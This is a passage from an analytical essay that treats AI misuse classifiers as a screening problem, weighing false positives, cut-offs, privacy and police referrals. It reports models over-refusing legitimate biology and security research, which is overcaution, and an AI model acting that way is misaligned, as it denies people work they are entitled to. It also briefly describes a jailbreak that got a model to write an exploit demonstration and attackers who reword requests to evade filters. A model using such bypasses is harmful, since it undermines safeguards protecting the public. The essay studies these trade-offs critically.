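| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
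| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

Even this small sample shows that the filter often blocked plainly harmless questions. One was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. Users whose questions were blocked saw an error message saying that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy", which is much more accusatory than the notice about mitochondria.

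Several other conclusions need more data. According to the test report, the classifier blocked high-school biology more than virology, but a gap of four or more questions would occur about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The 45 unblocked mathematics questions don't establish that mathematics is unaffected, because a block rate of 5% could produce the same result.

Exam questions are also unlike most of what people ask a model. The classifier blocked none of the computer security questions, which test knowledge of concepts, but in tests by the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 refused almost all the cybersecurity questions. Anyone who relied on the exam questions alone would have thought the model fine for security work. Because the sample contained no dangerous requests, it provides no evidence of how much misuse the filter stopped. The test report includes a warning that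 Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, as it did in August.

### How a low average hides a high rate

The classifier blocked 72% of the probe's questions in biology, virology, chemistry and medicine and none in the other four subjects, which gives the overall rate of 36%. More mathematics questions would have lowered that rate without any change in the classifier.

Larger tests showed the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, most of them science questions. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th.

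The 93.18% score was measured with fallback on, so Opus 4.8 had answered the blocked questions very well. For questions like these, fallback removes most of the harm from a false positive. It may help less with long projects. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap is only a rough indication of fallback's effect.

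Anthropic's launch figure is consistent with a total block on biology. Suppose that biology makes up 3% of sessions and every one of them involves a fallback, along with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then

0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 4%,

so more than 95% of sessions would still have no fallback. The same goes for the 0.05% flag rate of the weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5. If virologists wrote one in every thousand exchanges, the system could refuse half of theirs without exceeding that average.

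A common test of fairness is whether harmless members of different groups face the same false positive rate. At launch, Fable 5 clearly failed this test, because it blocked harmless biologists more often than harmless mathematicians. Equal rates aren't a sensible goal in themselves, since a company could achieve them by blocking more harmless mathematics questions. It may even be right to block virologists more often, because answers to their questions could do more harm if misused. But this is an argument for blocking the questions closest to misuse, not harmless biology questions such as those about giraffes.

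Unequal treatment by occupation can determine which diseases get studied. When LatchBio tested six open classifiers, the legitimate tasks they refused most often all named a disease or a well-known hazard. Five of the six refused a project to control malaria by spreading a genetic change through mosquitoes, and four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. Both diseases kill mostly in Africa. If commercial classifiers share this weakness, laboratories that work on African diseases will lose more AI help than those that study conditions such as baldness. A small laboratory may also struggle to produce the documents that trusted access requires.

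### Over-refusal in science and security

Models other than Fable 5 also block legitimate research. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in sets of three that shared a task but differed in target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a protein that is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled organism.

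Refusal rates for the ordinary human proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of these harmless requests, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so on this test the stricter version blocked more harmless work without any gain in safety. xAI's Grok 4.20 distinguished better between the two groups, refusing 3% of requests for the human proteins and 82% for the most dangerous targets. The 82% doesn't measure how much misuse was stopped, because many requests in the dangerous group could come from legitimate researchers. One request, for example, is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might help to neutralise it.

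The type of task made a large difference too. With harmless targets, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues stress that one refusal can stop an automated project altogether. If each of n steps has a chance p of a block, and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

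If each step has a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked, and blocks are independent, a ten-step project has a 65% chance of being blocked at least once. Real blocks are probably not independent, so some projects would never be blocked and others would be blocked repeatedly.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* reports that OpenAI's external filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine research tasks before the model could reason about them, while the model itself declined only another 4%. One of the routine tasks asks for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" would block this task regardless of its purpose.

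Other tests show almost no over-refusal. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 13 models answered between 97.2% and 100% of 144 harmless biology questions. These were science questions, some on sensitive topics, whereas the benchmarks with high refusal rates use professional research tasks and test different models. A company could make its model look better by choosing the easier set, so an over-refusal rate means little unless the company describes the requests.

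Security workers also have legitimate requests refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading system logs. The models are old and the study counted evasive answers as refusals, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

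Models refused students who explained that they were authorised 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Riskier requests don't seem to fully explain the gap, because when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that models associate such claims with attackers, who often pretend to be authorised. Honest defenders therefore have a reason to explain less, which leaves a human reviewer with less information for judging the exchange later.

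### Whether a deliberate block is an error

Anthropic blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Arguably, these blocks aren't errors, because the classifier did what the company wanted. The distinction is useful to engineers because better training data can fix mistakes, but removing deliberate blocks requires a change of policy.

Counting blocks as errors only when they depart from the policy is a bad way to measure harm to users, because a company could cut its false positive rate to zero by forbidding more. By that measure, the classifier would have been right about all 15 school biology questions under Fable 5's launch policy. In August, however, Anthropic called the blocks at launch false positives, and used the same term for very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. Medicine has the same convention. Even if a radiologist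 decides to recall women at the slightest doubt, every recalled woman who turns out to be healthy counts as a false positive.

A student whose question about giraffes is blocked loses the same answer whether the classifier malfunctioned or the company designed it to block such questions. A deliberate block may be worse for the student, because rewording the question is less likely to help.

A harder case is a virologist whose request would be dangerous coming from someone else. *BioSecBench-Refusal* similarly notes that its routine tasks, which come from published research, are not "perfectly safe". *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each type of request partly by how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. On this view, a company can be right to refuse the virologist,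 but it should still account for the legitimate work it blocked, which is hidden when the request is counted as a true positive.

A company could avoid the argument over which blocks count as false positives by publishing how often its classifier departs from policy and, separately, how often it blocks harmless users for any reason. To estimate the second rate for biology, reviewers could take a random sample of biology requests, exclude those from people who seem to mean harm, and count how many of the rest the classifier blocked. They would sometimes misjudge a user's intentions, but biologists would learn roughly how often to expect a block.

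## Weighing missed misuse against blocked legitimate use

A company can't tell from error rates alone whether blocking 50,000 harmless exchanges a day to stop 90 dangerous ones is worthwhile. It also has to decide how bad a wrong block is compared with an attack that gets through.

### Net benefit per exchange

This comparison uses five quantities introduced earlier: the base rate π, the sensitivity Se, the false positive rate FPR, the chance q that a true case ends in harm if nobody stops it, and the share e of that harm that the response prevents. It also uses three new ones: the loss L when a case ends in harm, the harm H of acting against someone harmless, and the cost C of running the classifier on one exchange.

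In a share π × Se of all exchanges, the classifier correctly flags a true case. Acting on that flag prevents a loss of q × e × L on average. But with probability 1 − q the user would never have hurt anyone, like the teenager who asks for a nerve gas recipe out of curiosity, and then the response does harm H for nothing. In a further share (1 − π) × FPR of exchanges, the classifier flags a harmless request, which also costs H. The net benefit per exchange screened is therefore

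π × Se × [q × e × L − (1 − q) × H] − (1 − π) × FPR × H − C.

The part in square brackets is the value of stopping one true case, or V for short.

Suppose that on the imaginary service a harmful outcome costs $5 million and a wrong block costs the user $1 in lost time. With q at 1 in 1,000 and e at 40%, V is about $2,000. The 90 true flags a day are then worth about $180,000 and the 50,000 false ones cost $50,000, so the net gain is $130,000 a day before running costs. Over 100 million exchanges, that is 0.13 cents each. If the classifier costs more than that per exchange to run, the service would do better without it, so a cheap first-stage probe can matter as much as an accurate one.

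Without running costs, screening is worthwhile when V / H is larger than the number of false flags per true flag. The imaginary service raises about 556 false flags for each true one, so the benefit of stopping one true case must exceed the harm of 556 wrong blocks. It easily does, because V is $2,000 and H is $1.

### The same flags with a police visit

If the service reports every flagged user to the police, and a visit to a harmless person is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, stopping a true case would have to be worth about 5.6 million wrong blocks, or $5.6 million in the example, to justify reporting. Even if reporting raised e from the 40% for a refusal to the maximum of 100%, it would prevent only 2.5 times as much harm, while the harm to innocent people would rise by a factor of 10,000.

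A classifier that never flagged a harmless request wouldn't justify this policy either. If police visits always worked, reporting a true case would prevent $5,000 of harm on average (a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $5 million). It would also do nearly $10,000 of harm on average, because 999 of every 1,000 people who made such requests would never have acted on them. V is therefore negative. In this example, a referral does more good than harm only if the chance that the person would cause the harm is above roughly 1 in 500. Staff would have to identify the few accounts that reach that level before anyone called the police.

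The same test can therefore justify a refusal but not a referral. The reverse can be true for personal violence, because V for a refusal is then close to zero or slightly negative.

### The cut-off rule

The same quantities also determine where to put the cut-off. Let p be the chance that an exchange with a given score is a true case. Blocking it gains V with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so blocking pays when p × V > (1 − p) × H. Putting in the full expression for V and rearranging gives

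p × q > H / (e × L + H).

The left side is the chance that this exchange would lead to harm. The right side is about 1 in 2 million for the imaginary service. Since q is 1 in 1,000, the service should block any exchange with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a true case.

Every cut-off implies some ratio of V to H, even if nobody chose it. J. Dowie writes in slides for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that "Preferences are embedded in cut-offs". Dowie's example is an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, on which a cut-off of 10 gives the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. If "best balance" means the highest sum of the two, whoever adopts that cut-off treats one caught case as worth (1 − π) / π false alarms. At the 5% prevalence in Dowie's example, the ratio is 19 to 1, which may well be reasonable. But if misuse occurs in one exchange in a million, an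 engineer who tunes a misuse classifier this way on a balanced benchmark is unknowingly treating one stopped case as worth 999,999 wrong blocks.

#### The average flag and the marginal flag

A screening programme can do more good than harm overall even if its cut-off is too low. Suppose the imaginary service lowers its cut-off and catches 95 dangerous exchanges a day instead of 90, but doubles its false flags.

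| | Old cut-off | New cut-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags a day | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| False flags a day | 50,000 | 100,000 | +50,000 |
| False flags per true flag | 556 | 1,053 | 10,000 among the added flags |
| Net benefit a day, before running costs | $130,000 | $90,000 | −$40,000 |

At the new setting, the company could truthfully say that screening produces $90,000 of benefit a day. The last adjustment would still have lost $40,000, because the added flags are much worse than the average ones. A classifier's first flags are usually its best, so the average almost always makes the most recent tightening look better than it is.

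Bowel cancer screening in England shows how large the gap can be. The programme tests stool samples for traces of blood. NHS England (2026) announced in January that it would lower the threshold for further investigation from 120 micrograms of blood per gram to 80, which means 35% more colonoscopies. According to Bowel Cancer UK's *NHS to increase sensitivity of bowel cancer screening in England* (2026), this should find about 600 more cancers a year, or around 11% more. The added colonoscopies should therefore find cancer about a third as often as the existing ones do.

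According to the RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, the programme called back 83,112 people in 2023–24 and found 5,320 cancers, or one for every 16 people. If callbacks also rise by 35%, the extra ones will find about one cancer for every 48 people, and this second rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to lower the threshold. Lowering it can still be well worth doing, particularly as the change should also find 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps, which doctors can remove before they turn cancerous.

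### Wilde's argument against screening for rare problems

The best-known worked example of this trade-off outside medicine is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. It describes a hypothetical lie detector screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. The council assumed an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90, which it considered higher than real polygraphs could achieve, and compared a "suspicious" threshold with a "friendly" one.

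| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Loyal employees who fail per spy caught | 200 | 20 |

The committee called this "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal people and missing too many spies. The marginal tradeoff is worse than it appears from the table. Moving from the friendly threshold to the suspicious one catches six more spies but implicates 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy.

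Vera Wilde has turned this example into a general argument. According to CCC's *Chat Control* (2023), the abstract of a talk Wilde gave to the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, mass screening backfires when the problem is rare, no reliable test can show who really has it, and secondary screening of people who test positive does substantial harm. Wilde's slides for a later talk redo the polygraph table at the scale of Chat Control. The conclusion on wildetruth about such screening is that "the structure of the world dooms them to net harm society", and that better technology can't change this.

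Misuse of AI surely meets the first condition, rarity, at least when the unit is one exchange. But rarity only determines how many false flags come with each true one, not whether 556 refusals are too many. In the example where each block costs $1, they aren't. Wrecking two hundred careers for each spy caught does much more harm than making 556 people rephrase a question.

Additional context can also make a flag more informative. In *The Other Side of Bayes*, Shaywitz (2026) shares many doctors' concern about testing healthy people for ever more conditions, but argues that screening could become much more informative if AI helped doctors interpret each result using a person's earlier results and other data. He describes a study of nearly 30,000 patients in which models predicted serious prostate cancer. When the models could use earlier scans and clinical records, specificity rose from under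 30% to over 90%, while sensitivity stayed around 90%. AI providers could similarly judge a flagged request using the account's history, which might distinguish a working virologist from someone who opened an account yesterday.

More history doesn't always help, though. The speed at which a man's PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer) rises added little information beyond the PSA level itself, although researchers had hoped it would add a lot. Unlike a tumour, an attacker can also build up an innocent-looking history on purpose. The extra context is useful but optional for a refusal, but it is essential for a ban or a referral, and a company would have to show that it works.

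Wilde's second condition, that nobody can check the answers, is partly true of AI. The contrast on wildetruth is between lie detection and treating urinary infections in Denmark, where a laboratory result arrives about three days after the doctor has to decide on antibiotics. Researchers could therefore score every decision, and in a simulation they found that doctors with AI help could cut overprescribing by 15% to 20% without leaving more infections untreated. Lie detection has no comparable check, because there is often no way to establish what an examinee was hiding.

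Misuse classifiers fall somewhere between the two. Experts can read a flagged exchange and judge whether the answer would have been dangerous, which is roughly what a refusal depends on. A referral depends on whether the user meant harm, which experts usually can't tell, though an investigation may turn up other evidence, such as a purchase or a threat to a named person. The polygraph lacks a more accurate follow-up test, so the committee advised using a failed polygraph only to trigger a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. The same advice suits flags that could lead to a ban or a referral.

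The third condition, harmful follow-up, clearly separates mild responses from severe ones. A user whose request goes to a weaker model faces no secondary screening, but a person who comes under suspicion does. The National Research Council cites an earlier commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and that the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some of them for years. Wilde's argument is strong against sending raw flags to the police but weak against refusals, provided that each wrong block does little harm. Even at $1 each, 50,000 wrong blocks a day cost over $18 million a year, and a company that doesn't know q or e can't show that it gets anything for the money.

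Wilde has since revised the argument. *Multiverse Policy Analysis, Pha*, a post on wildetruth, describes four ways in which screening has effects. Screening can classify people, deter them or teach them to evade it, and get them to volunteer information, and it uses up resources that could have gone elsewhere. A programme could therefore do good despite poor predictive value, and Wilde, a longtime critic of the polygraph, concedes that this looks especially plausible for polygraphs. The post calls earlier analyses, including the 2003 report, methodologically obsolete. That is too harsh, because the report's committee discussed deterrence and admissions at length. It thought both likely, but found strikingly little evidence about what produces deterrence.

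The net-benefit formula has the gap that Wilde describes. It doesn't count would-be attackers who never try because they expect a block, attackers who learn to disguise their requests, or the work that engineers would otherwise have done. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers on its safeguards, and the work they left should count against those safeguards. Nobody knows whether these omissions make screening look better or worse than it is. Wilde wants whoever proposes a programme to bear the burden of proof and independent reviewers to judge the evidence, which still seems right after the revision.

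### Whether a catastrophe justifies any number of false positives

Some people use the same arithmetic to argue the opposite, that no number of wrong blocks can outweigh L if L is large enough.

In the earlier example, one true case in a million leads to an outbreak that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, L is $10 trillion. If every dangerous exchange on the imaginary service is of this kind and refusals prevent 40% of the risk, stopping a true case is worth $4 million, over 7,000 times what a refusal needs to break even.

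By the rule above, the service should now block any exchange with more than a 1 in 4 million chance of being a true case. But a random exchange already has a 1 in 1 million chance, so the service would have to block everything except exchanges its classifier could show to be at least four times safer than average.

This result rests on guesses about q and e, which is one reason to distrust it. If q were 1,000 times smaller and refusals prevented only 1% of the risk, because serious attackers disguise their requests or go to another model, V would drop from $4 million to about $100 and the same blocks would do net harm. For biology, uncertainty on this scale is realistic. The polygraph committee refused to base policy on such calculations, partly because the science was too weak to supply the numbers and partly because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh harms such as lower staff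 morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. These are good reasons not to treat the formula's output as conclusive, but the formula can still help work out what someone would have to believe for a given cut-off to make sense.

The $1 price of a wrong block is even less reliable when the blocked users include people working to prevent the catastrophe. With the figures above, refusals would prevent one pandemic about every 76 years. Over the same period, the service would wrongly block more than a billion exchanges, some of them from people developing vaccines and tests. If the lost work would have prevented an equally bad pandemic more often than once in 76 years, the filter would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Raising L doesn't change this, because L is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The polygraph committee likewise counted the loss of essential staff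 who were falsely judged to be risks as a threat to national security.

Blocking legitimate use probably does even more harm in cybersecurity. Anthropic points to a long-held view among security researchers that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A filter that stops everyone from looking for flaws could easily leave software less safe.

Finally, the argument sets no limit on how strict a classifier should be. No classifier catches everything, so some chance of catastrophe remains after each tightening, and anyone can cite that chance to demand another. In theory, a finite L implies a best cut-off, but people who rely on this argument seldom commit to a value for L.

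There is still a case for low cut-offs in a few areas where a miss could be catastrophic and a wrong block would do little harm. The polygraph committee accepted that setting a threshold to flag people readily made sense when false positives did little harm, and more sense the more damage a missed case could do.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers follow a cut-off policy of this kind by deliberately blocking a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

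The margin has two purposes. The first follows from the cut-off rule, under which a company should block even requests that are very probably harmless if a miss is much worse than a wrong block. The second is to catch attackers who reword their requests to lower the score, which the rule doesn't account for because it takes each score at face value. If a typical trick lowers the score by a certain amount, lowering the cut-off by the same amount still catches the disguised request. Radiologists don't need this buffer because tumours don't change in response to the cut-off. Anthropic believes the jailbreaks people had reported for Fable 5 got only into the margin or slightly past it, and not as far as the behaviour it most wants to prevent.

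H is fairly small here, since a blocked user usually gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, so the user loses only some of the benefit. Anthropic also says it accepted the false positives to make the model's other capabilities widely available. If the only alternative was to keep Fable 5 from the public, the margin did not leave blocked users worse off, because they would have used Opus 4.8 anyway.

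That is an argument for having a margin, but not for making it this size. Once the model is out, the margin should be compared with a slightly narrower one. Many of the requests inside it are for help finding flaws that other tools can also find, and blocking one of those prevents almost no harm in itself. The benefit has to come from blocking the occasional high-risk request that the classifier mistakes for a low-risk one. To judge the outer part of the margin, a reader would need to know how many harmless requests it blocks for each of these high-risk ones, but neither of Anthropic's two posts on the subject gives that number. Anthropic later narrowed the equivalent margin in its biology filter.

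### The export controls of June 2026

The size of the margin became a political issue three days after Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

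Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. As far as Anthropic could tell, the bypass consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would, if applied as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments". This dispute is a real example of the missing stopping point. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness.

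Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users had Fable 5 back the next day.

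If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier made the net benefit of screening worse. An attacker could get the same help from almost any other model, so e for the newly blocked requests was close to zero, and the extra false flags came with practically no benefit. But the same technique might have worked on more dangerous flaws that only Fable 5 could find, in which case blocking it early was sensible. The government may also have known something it didn't put in the letter. Anthropic's own calculation was different too, because a stricter classifier that annoyed some programmers was far better than having no model to offer.

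Under the UK National Screening Committee's twentieth criterion, pressure to make a test more sensitive "should be anticipated", and decisions about sensitivity should be "scientifically justifiable to the public". In June the pressure came from a government rather than the public, but the criterion still applies. Anthropic anticipated that some jailbreaks would succeed and said so at launch, but nobody had prepared a rule for how to respond to one. Anthropic acknowledges that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is or when to act.

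Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak for finding Log4Shell would score zero on it today. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored zero too, since Anthropic says its own tests showed that other models could do the same. The scale would have carried more weight if it had been written before the dispute by someone other than the company whose model was in question.

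England's switch to a more sensitive bowel cancer test has been much slower. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) dates the recommendation to 2018. A pilot came before the national rollout, which Hospital Healthcare reports will take until March 2028. Ten years would be too long to wait for a defence against software attacks, and Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks. But speed doesn't explain the difference in what the NHS and Anthropic told the public. The NHS published how many extra cancers it expected to find and how many extra colonoscopies that would take. Anthropic published the 99% figure, but said only that harmless coding requests would trigger the classifier "more often".

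## How screened users differ from patients

The ninth British criterion rules out any programme with "no prospect of benefit for the individual screened". Nearly all AI misuse screening fails this criterion. A chemist who asks a model about pesticides gains nothing from having the question screened, and an attacker is worse off. Unlike tumours, some users also try to avoid detection, which affects how well the classifier works and how much a company can safely disclose about it.

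### Why medicine insists on personal benefit

A review group for the UK National Screening Committee (2015) recommended giving no further consideration "as a screening programme" to a test that can't benefit the person tested. This rule partly marks the limits of the committee's job. A government could still defend such a test on other grounds, such as security.

The group had first asked doctors, charities and the public whether the UK National Screening Committee should consider screening for purposes other than directly benefiting the health of the person screened. According to the committee, 43 respondents said yes, 32 said no and 22 skipped the question. Supporters mostly had relatives in mind, such as parents who learn that their child has an inherited disease and can then decide whether to have another. Opponents worried about individual choice and confidentiality. The committee's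 *UK NSC ethical framework for screening* (2021) allows benefits to others to count, but only if the person screened might benefit too.

In medical screening, the person who bears the harms can also benefit. A mammogram may lead to a needless biopsy, but it may also save the woman's life, and she can decide whether to take that chance. In misuse screening, the people wrongly blocked are mainly biologists, security workers and others whose work resembles an attack, while the benefit goes to the public. Misuse screening can therefore do more good than harm overall and still leave the same small group worse off each time.

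A few kinds of AI screening meet the rule. The suicide-risk classifier on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, is meant to help the user. A company could also argue that misuse screening benefits every user because the company would not have released the model without it. Anthropic makes roughly this argument for Fable 5, and it has some merit. But the same argument would justify any condition the company chose to impose, because the company decides what happens if users refuse.

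### Tests that protect other people

Blood services, border authorities and airports screen people mainly to protect others, so their screening is more like misuse screening than a mammogram is.

| Test | Whom it protects | What the tested person gains | What follows a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection tests on donated blood | Patients who receive the blood | News of an infection that doctors may be able to treat | The service discards the blood and tells the donor |
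| Tuberculosis checks on immigrants | People in the destination country | A diagnosis and a chance of treatment | Further tests, then treatment before travel |
| Airport security | People on the plane and on the ground | Protection from the other passengers | An officer opens the bag |
| AI misuse screening | The public | Little beyond what everyone gains | Usually a refusal or a weaker model's answer, with no further check |

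Airport security is the closest match to screening AI users. Almost every passenger is harmless, the few who aren't try to hide it, and nobody can decline the search and still fly. But an officer can settle most alarms within minutes by looking in the bag, and doesn't keep a copy of its contents. AI companies store conversations, which can be as private as a diary, and rereading a flagged conversation often doesn't reveal whether the user is dangerous.

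None of these tests depends on the tested person benefiting, so they need a different justification. The usual one, familiar from human rights law, requires necessity, proportionality, the least intrusive effective means, and redress.

Screening is necessary only if the danger is serious and other measures would leave too much of it. A model that can't help anyone make a weapon doesn't need a weapons classifier. If a model can help, the company should still ask how much a classifier adds to later checks, such as those by firms that make DNA to order. The British committee's sixteenth criterion similarly requires planners to consider all other ways of managing a disease before choosing screening.

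Proportionality limits the burden that screening may place on any one harmless person. Adding up harms and benefits can't set that limit, because a tiny gain for each of 100 million people can outweigh the ruin of one. Losing an answer to a mistaken block is a small enough burden to impose on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, but a police raid is not, even if the total benefits exceed the total harms.

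The third condition is to use the gentlest measure that works. This rules out banning an account when refusing a request is enough, or having staff read a whole conversation when a short excerpt would do. It also rules out gentle measures that don't work, since even a small intrusion needs some result to justify it.

Redress means that people can find out about a wrong decision, challenge it and have it corrected. It matters more for AI users than for patients because AI users, unlike patients, can't decline to be screened.

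### What users know and what they agree to

The British government guidance *The pros and cons of screening* states that screening "should always be a personal choice", with accurate and balanced information at each step. AI users agree to screening by accepting terms of service, which is a choice only in a limited sense. To make an informed choice, people must know and understand what will happen, and be able to refuse without losing something unrelated. A woman can decline a mammogram and keep her doctor, but someone who refuses to let a classifier read their messages can't use the service at all, even for help with a recipe.

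Most people don't seem to know much about what they are accepting either. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 covered six facts about how companies handle AI chats, such as that employees may review them. Only 25% knew that courts and the police can demand a chat with a subpoena, and 43% knew none of the six. DuckDuckGo has an interest in the result because it sells a private AI chat service, and it didn't weight the answers. But even if the public were much better informed than the survey suggests, tens of millions of people would still have agreed to something they didn't know about.

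Even well-informed users couldn't freely choose whether to accept misuse screening, because a company that let them opt out would let attackers opt out too, so consent can't justify the programme. Users are still owed honest notice, and the committee's ethical framework is a fair guide to what that involves. Under it, the people who run screening should consider the views of those affected and clearly explain the reasons for their policies. Anyone who decides for someone who can't choose should know the balance of benefits and harms. For AI, this would include the parents of young users. A company that followed the framework would, for instance, consult biologists before it blocked biology requests and explain the block to them afterwards.

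Anthropic already gives a good deal of notice about refusals, on its help page and in the message users see when a request goes to a weaker model.

#### Police reports

Users can find out much less about the follow-up that could hurt them most. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a company reports a private conversation to the authorities without being asked. It sets out eight conditions, drawn mainly from American rules on when a therapist or an email provider may break confidentiality.

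Four conditions are indispensable. The conversation must reveal a risk of serious physical harm, a person must decide based on facts in it, and the company must hand over only what is needed and publish its criteria in advance. Two more conditions, that the harm is imminent and the target identifiable, apply unless the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon. The last two are recommendations that companies send self-harm cases to crisis services instead of the police, and that the state separately control whether prosecutors may use the conversation to punish its author.

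Cheon and colleagues then compared 27 public documents from six American companies with these conditions. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent physical danger to others and stated that trained staff decide. That result depends on which document governs, because OpenAI's privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect property. Anthropic's policy mentions serious harm to people or property and reserves "sole discretion". None of the six published which facts decide a case or promised to tell users after a referral, although five tell users about government requests. The three people who judged the documents also wrote the study. A company's practice may be more careful than its published policy, but users can't rely on safeguards they can't know about.

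Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge should review any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. A case in Florida shows why this matters. In September 2026 a woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's system flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. Checking whether she was about to shoot anyone was clearly reasonable. Punishing her for the messages is a separate matter, because some laws on threats assume that the threat reaches another person, or at least that another person could see it.

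### What the public accepts

The British criteria also require public acceptance, and for AI there are some surveys, mostly on what companies should pass on and to whom.

Most Canadians polled a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting wanted AI companies to be required to report some users. In Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), a poll of 4,005 adults, 32% wanted the law to require reports of even potentially illegal use, and another 45% wanted it to cover only illegal use. The second option would require companies to tell whether use is illegal before reporting anyone, and the question didn't mention false alarms. In a survey by The Logic, a Canadian business publication, 77% of subscribers backed compulsory reports of suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies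 with their privacy. Subscribers to a business publication aren't typical, but *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) found similar unease. In its representative sample of 1,454 Canadians, 79% were concerned about chatbots violating privacy.

Americans look much less willing, at least when the question is general. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 62% said technology companies should prioritize protecting consumers' data, while 20% chose cooperating with the government against terrorism and crime.

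The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each in which somebody shared the users' conversations with an outside organisation. The users rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and the average was 37.6. The ratings didn't detectably depend on who received the conversations or why, even if the purpose was fighting terrorism, but they did depend on how the conversations were shared. Scenarios in which users weren't told scored about 4 points lower than those in which they had consented, and leaving in personal details lowered the score by another 2 points.

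Notifying users without asking for their consent scored about as well as asking for it. This is encouraging for a programme that can offer notice but not choice, though all these effects are small compared with the differences between individuals' answers. Even with anonymisation and users' consent, the baseline scenario, in which a hospital received the conversations, rated only about 41.

These results don't really conflict. The Canadian polls were about people who might be breaking the law or about to hurt someone, while the scenarios in the experiment involved sharing everyone's conversations, or all those on some subject. People can reasonably support the first and reject the second. But a company can find the few dangerous conversations only by scanning all of them, and none of these surveys shows what people think of that scanning once they know how many harmless users it would flag.

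### When the target reacts to the test

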